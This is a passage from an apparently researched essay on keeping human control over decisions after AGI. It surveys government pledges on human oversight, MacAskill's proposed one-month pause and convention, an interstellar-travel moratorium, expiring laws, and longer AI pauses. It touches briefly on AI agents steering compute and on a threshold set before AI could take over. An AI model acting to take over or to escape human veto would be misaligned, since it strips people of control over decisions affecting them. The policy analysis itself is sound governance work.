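Those systems might also go beyond their instructions. Congress had asked the Philadelphia delegates only to revise the Articles of Confederation, which the states could amend only if all of them agreed. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and declared that nine of the thirteen states would be enough to bring it into force among them. Most Americans are now glad they did, but the delegates had a clear and recent mandate and dropped it within weeks because they thought they had a better idea. The political theorist Jon Elster, whose terms Ginsburg and colleagues use, calls limits set by the body that creates a drafting group "upstream" constraints, and limits that come from the need for later approval "downstream" constraints. In 1787 the upstream constraints failed, and other people had a say only through the downstream one, ratification by the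 states.

That suggests having people set rules in advance and give final approval to a short list of decisions, such as changes to those rules. At a tenfold speed-up, this looks like the most realistic way for large numbers of people to keep some control. At a hundredfold speed-up, it could still work if AI systems reliably follow the rules and people can delay every decision on the list until they have voted. Otherwise people would have no part in the decisions in practice, whatever the law said. They might still live very well, since an AI system could look after their interests without consulting them. But they could not learn from one decision and apply the lesson to the next, except through what the AI had learned.

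### Human control in late 2026

AI companies offer an early look at how these roles change. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed people in October 2026, which limits how fast the work can go. If the number of changes grew tenfold and the same engineers gave each change they handled as much attention as now, the share needing them would have to fall below 9%. With a hundredfold increase, it would have to fall below 1%. The 88% figure measures how often people take part, not how well they understand what they are steering. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. People presumably set the limits on how the agents do this, so for some of the work they may have moved from making decisions to writing rules.

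Governments have begun to promise that humans will stay in charge. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept. He aims to get agreement on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. One guardrail is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

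Being able to step in is closer to having a veto than to making decisions. An AI system could decide almost everything by itself and still meet this guardrail, as long as somebody could stop it. The statement doesn't specify who "we" are, how quickly they must be able to act, or whether they have to understand what they are stopping. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which could answer some of these questions. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Nobody can yet be sure, then, of noticing when such a system goes wrong.

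The United States and China have discussed a narrower commitment on military AI. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first standard is broader, since it covers a drone choosing between two targets, which might not count as a major military action. A human could also be "involved" by planning an operation for a month or by pressing a button to approve it ten seconds after a computer recommends it.

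China's account is weaker. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control of AI, but doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions. Trump warned in the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

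The two governments had put a little more in writing two months earlier. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A working channel could save hours in a crisis, which would matter a great deal if events moved ten times faster than in 1962. But it only helps people talk to each other and doesn't require either government to wait for an answer.

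Neither Burnham's guardrails nor the understandings between Washington and Beijing require people to make any civilian decision themselves, such as whether to give digital minds the vote or how to divide up space.

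## Proposals to gain time for the decisions

The pace of change after AGI depends partly on what people allow. Governments could slow AI development, which would slow nearly everything that follows from it. They could also let technology advance but postpone particular decisions, for example by forbidding anyone to send probes to other stars.

These approaches affect the gap between turning points differently. Suppose again that AGI would arrive in January 2032 and people would finish dividing up space in December 2033. A ten-year halt before AGI moves the dates to January 2042 and December 2043, which are still 23 months apart. People get ten more years to prepare, but no more time to learn from the first decision before facing the last. A five-year pause that begins once AGI exists moves only the second date, to December 2038. A ban on leaving the Solar System until 2100 would, if it held,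 put 68 years between AGI and the first departures, but it would not slow decisions about constitutions or digital minds.

### A month to write the rules

MacAskill sketched a plan to gain a little time in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a work-in-progress note that Forethought published in January 2026. Governments would first agree on a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. The threshold has to come early enough that AI cannot yet take over and no country is so far ahead that its rivals can no longer threaten it effectively. It also has to come late enough that politicians can see the explosion approaching and AI can help them deliberate.

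Experts might struggle to recognise that moment. In October 2026, METR found a marked acceleration at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its own research. Members of a panel that had to decide that month whether the threshold had been crossed could reasonably have disagreed.

The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel gave its verdict, and would host a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well and did not try to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). MacAskill expects the United States would still have the final say, much as it did over the text of the UN Charter.

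The delegates would draft treaties on about ten subjects:

- limits on further AI development
- investment in AI safety
- who may have superintelligence, and with what safeguards
- newly valuable resources on Earth, such as deuterium in the oceans for fusion power
- resources in space
- new weapons and other disruptive technologies, such as advanced persuasion
- the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police
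- ways for people to keep economic power once nobody needs their labour
- the rights of digital beings
- problems that nobody has thought of yet

With a month for ten subjects, delegates who take them in turn have three days for each, whereas a typical national constitution took ten months. Ten committees working in parallel could each have the full month. But MacAskill wants to handle the subjects together partly because they interact. For example, giving digital beings the vote would change what it takes to protect democracy. Ten subjects make 45 pairs, so one joint meeting for each pair would mean three meetings every two days.

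Much therefore depends on the drafts that delegates bring. MacAskill notes that most of the work on a new constitution often happens well before the convention, and he hopes that a planned event would give think tanks a reason to prepare. If delegates arrived with ten good drafts, three days might be enough to bargain over the last disputed clauses of each. Otherwise, they would probably end up choosing between texts that AI had written that week.

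He has two other reasons for bundling the subjects. Politicians will face many of them at about the same time anyway, and a general convention can deal with surprises that no specialised treaty covers. Bundling would also let a country give way on space in return for something it wanted on AI. But a quarrel over one subject could delay the other nine. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests agreement may be most feasible on questions that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the Solar System. Negotiators would lose that advantage if they discussed such settlement in the same month as control of superintelligence.

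### Would the pause happen, and would it matter?

Although the United States would have little obvious reason to stop while it was winning, MacAskill argues that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal its models, cut off its chip supplies or attack first. He also expects political leaders to feel uneasy about an explosion that could undermine their own positions, and he thinks they act on ideology as well as national interest. The country would give up very little by pausing compared with the wealth it was about to gain.

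A leader can safely pause for a month only if its lead over rivals is longer than that. MacAskill expects it to be but admits that the plan might fail otherwise. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Catching up with a paused leader might also take a rival longer than the length of the lead, because the rival would have less to copy as it drew closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. These numbers are illustrative, but all of them are longer than a month.

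Enforcement is the harder problem. If the United States would soon hold most of the power, it could ignore the treaties it had signed. MacAskill replies that it might choose to keep its word, or that the treaties could require further AI development to go through an international project. The second answer is better, but delegates would then have to set up that project in the same month. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says it is unclear whether enforcement and the technical details would work in practice. The pause also covers only the drafting, so countries would have to ratify the treaties after rapid technological progress had resumed.

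The plan also depends on the explosion happening at a moderate speed. If AI takes off within days or weeks, the delegates will arrive too late, and if it takes decades, ordinary politics can probably handle it. MacAskill's best guess is a build-up over several months or a few years. He suggests that governments could guard against a faster one by agreeing beforehand that the pause starts as soon as AI crosses the threshold. He sees no significant downside to holding the convention even if progress is slow.

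A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what would happen if there was no explosion. Everybody might wait for a singularity that never came and neglect the dangers that build up as AI improves gradually. The panel might also declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. But the commenter also thought some countries might make larger concessions if they believed they would never have to honour them. MacAskill says earlier conferences could still go ahead, and he calls immediate regulation of each issue the most compelling alternative to his plan. He does not currently intend to pursue this line of work.

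The convention would separate the turning points only if the delegates used the time to agree on longer delays. A one-month pause at the start delays all the turning points by a month, and drafting the treaty brings decisions about space and digital rights forward into the same month as decisions about AI. MacAskill hopes the delegates might agree on such delays, either by extending the pause or by restricting the race for resources in space.

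### Postponing departure for the stars

Postponing the settlement of other star systems would probably do less harm than postponing any other late decision. Most of the journeys would take billions of years anyway, so a delay until 2100 would make very little difference. Forethought tentatively suggests a moratorium on interstellar travel that lasts either until a fixed date such as 2100 or until people can devise and enforce good government across space.

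Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by MacAskill, proposes a more modest step. Any new law or treaty about space could include a clause that allows travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, or only for science. He thinks an advocate could add such a clause without much pushback. Officials don't seriously discuss rapid expansion into space, presumably because they consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

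If governments make a promise because they think it will never matter, it could easily fail once it does. According to *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023), the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is still the only formal legal limit on sovereignty in space. It has 110 parties, including every state that can reach space. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to extend it, but only a handful of states ratified it, none of them spacefaring, and most scholars consider it a failure. A ban on interstellar launches would also have to work every time, because nobody could recall or overtake a fast probe. Forethought therefore suggests intense checks on the payload of every launch beyond Earth orbit, and export controls on the technology machines would need to copy themselves.

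The ban would still leave the resources of the Solar System open to whoever got there first. MacAskill would like to delay that race too, perhaps with rules that take effect once an intelligence explosion has begun or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The 1% trigger might not give much warning. If the space economy doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% to 100% of Earth's in under seven years, or in under seven months if it doubled every month.

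Without a rule of this kind, postponing the launches might not postpone the decision. Suppose one country came to dominate the Solar System by 2060 and its leaders used each secure term in office to prepare a longer one. They could obey the ban for another 40 years and then legally take every star within reach. A moratorium on interstellar travel puts decades between the early and late turning points only if power within the Solar System stays divided in the meantime.

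### Commitments that expire

MacAskill also proposes that all major new laws and institutions should lapse unless someone renews them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living generation, so every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, a more recent example, started under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members began to negotiate permanent agreements after five years and brought them into force four years later.

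The case for expiry is strongest where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, and MacAskill puts the use of space and the rights of AI systems in that category. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued for locking in a way of deliberating that leaves room for experiments, rather than today's best guesses about the ideal future. He thinks the US Constitutional Convention did this.

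Choosing how long such a commitment should last is hard when history speeds up, because a term of 19 years could be far too long. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire once the world has done a certain amount of computation. Suppose parliament sets that amount at what the world would do in 20 years at today's rate, and computing power doubles every six months. The first term would last about two years and five months, the second only six months, and the third less than four. Unaided humans would soon spend all their time on renewals. A term that starts as a number of calendar years and can shorten only to some minimum, such as two years, would be more practical.

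Temporary rules sometimes become permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the size of battle fleets, lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew. Finke examined both treaties and several other agreements on weapons and the environment, and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole agreement.

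How long a measure lasts depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. Jefferson's laws would expire unless a legislature renewed them. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the reverse in a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. According to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would continue until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it. If the bill became law, a deadlocked Congress could therefore leave the halt in force indefinitely without voting to extend it.

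Legislatures would miss more deadlines if events moved ten times faster, so the default rule that applies when they don't act would often decide the outcome. It seems sensible to choose the default that is easier to undo. A ban on interstellar probes should continue until governments agree to lift it, because they can permit a launch later but can't reverse one. Basic protections for digital minds should also continue, since letting them lapse by accident could cause enormous suffering.

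Voting rights for digital minds can hardly be temporary. If a country gave them the vote for a ten-year trial, they could outnumber human voters long before the trial was over and would then decide whether it ended. But a legislature can withhold the vote for ten years and then reconsider, which would move one late turning point well away from AGI. This delay would be less useful if the owners of digital minds became powerful enough in those ten years to dictate the decision.

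### Slowing AI down

Postponing decisions one by one requires a separate agreement for each, and someone must have foreseen the decision. Slowing AI would also delay decisions nobody foresaw. If governments halved the pace of everything after AGI, the 23 months between its arrival and the division of space would become 46.

MacAskill sees two main obstacles to a slowdown. China could speed up if the United States slowed down, and limits on software research are hard to enforce. He still has some hope, because few leaders would want an economy that doubles every six months, and each country would probably notice if the other started to race and could then respond in kind. Governments could keep humans involved in AI research. They could also stop companies from pooling their chips, since pooling would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. The industrial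 stage would be easier to slow, because governments could agree to limit how many power stations or chips they build each year, and rivals could count them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends a pause after AGI is ready but before its full deployment. Safety researchers could then study the actual system for the first time, so he expects them to learn most in the first weeks and months. In many of his models, the best pause lasts several months or a few years. He considers only the interests of people alive now, 170,000 of whom die every day, so a longtermist would probably accept a longer delay. Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The pause Bostrom recommends would separate the early turning point from the later ones, but perhaps not by enough time to found a new institution.

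Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would leave more time. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. People would have five years with expert-level AI advice to debate constitutions and digital minds before superintelligence arrived. Of the plans to slow AI as a whole, this one would put the most time between the turning points.

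Gan doubts that such a pause would last unless its terms were very good. Computing power keeps growing while AI development stands still, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In the model's main example, the trailing country could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause but in only 5.7 months two years later. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, still short of the 60 months Plan A needs, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. The result depends on computing power doubling every six months, so a treaty that also limited chip production could last longer.

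The same growth could further compress the period after a pause. Bostrom warns that the chips and algorithms accumulated during a pause could cause explosive progress when it ends. Under Gan's assumptions, five years of growth would multiply computing power by about 1,000 and let AI research at any given level of ability run 32 times as fast. Governments that paused for five years and then removed all limits might gain time for the first decisions but leave less for the later ones.

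*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the longest halt. In the paper, presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call for the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops dangerous AI development for as long as necessary, potentially decades. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22 and keep track of AI chips. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, a training run that now takes 59,000 chips would take one.

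Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough to solve alignment. They would lift the restrictions only after researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and reached a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. They admit that the agreement might not last that long. Leaders might come to fear a secret project so much that they abandoned the treaty and built superintelligence themselves. Bostrom worries, conversely, that a short moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. However, companies sure of the end date might spend the term preparing to race.

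Pausing alone would gain the United States much less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar that is not law, would pause advanced AI in the United States until a new federal agency has rules in place, and would ban superintelligence outright. Its definition of superintelligence includes AI that only matches humans across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover AGI too. The bill would also commit the country to seeking international agreements.

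A halt before AGI would delay the whole period without lengthening it. But if the halt lasted 20 years, work that takes decades to produce results would again be worth starting, even if every turning point then fell within a two-year period. A halt could also change the order of the turning points. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might want to deal with the concentration of power before they lift the halt. In that case, people would settle part of the constitutional question before AGI existed, and so without its help.
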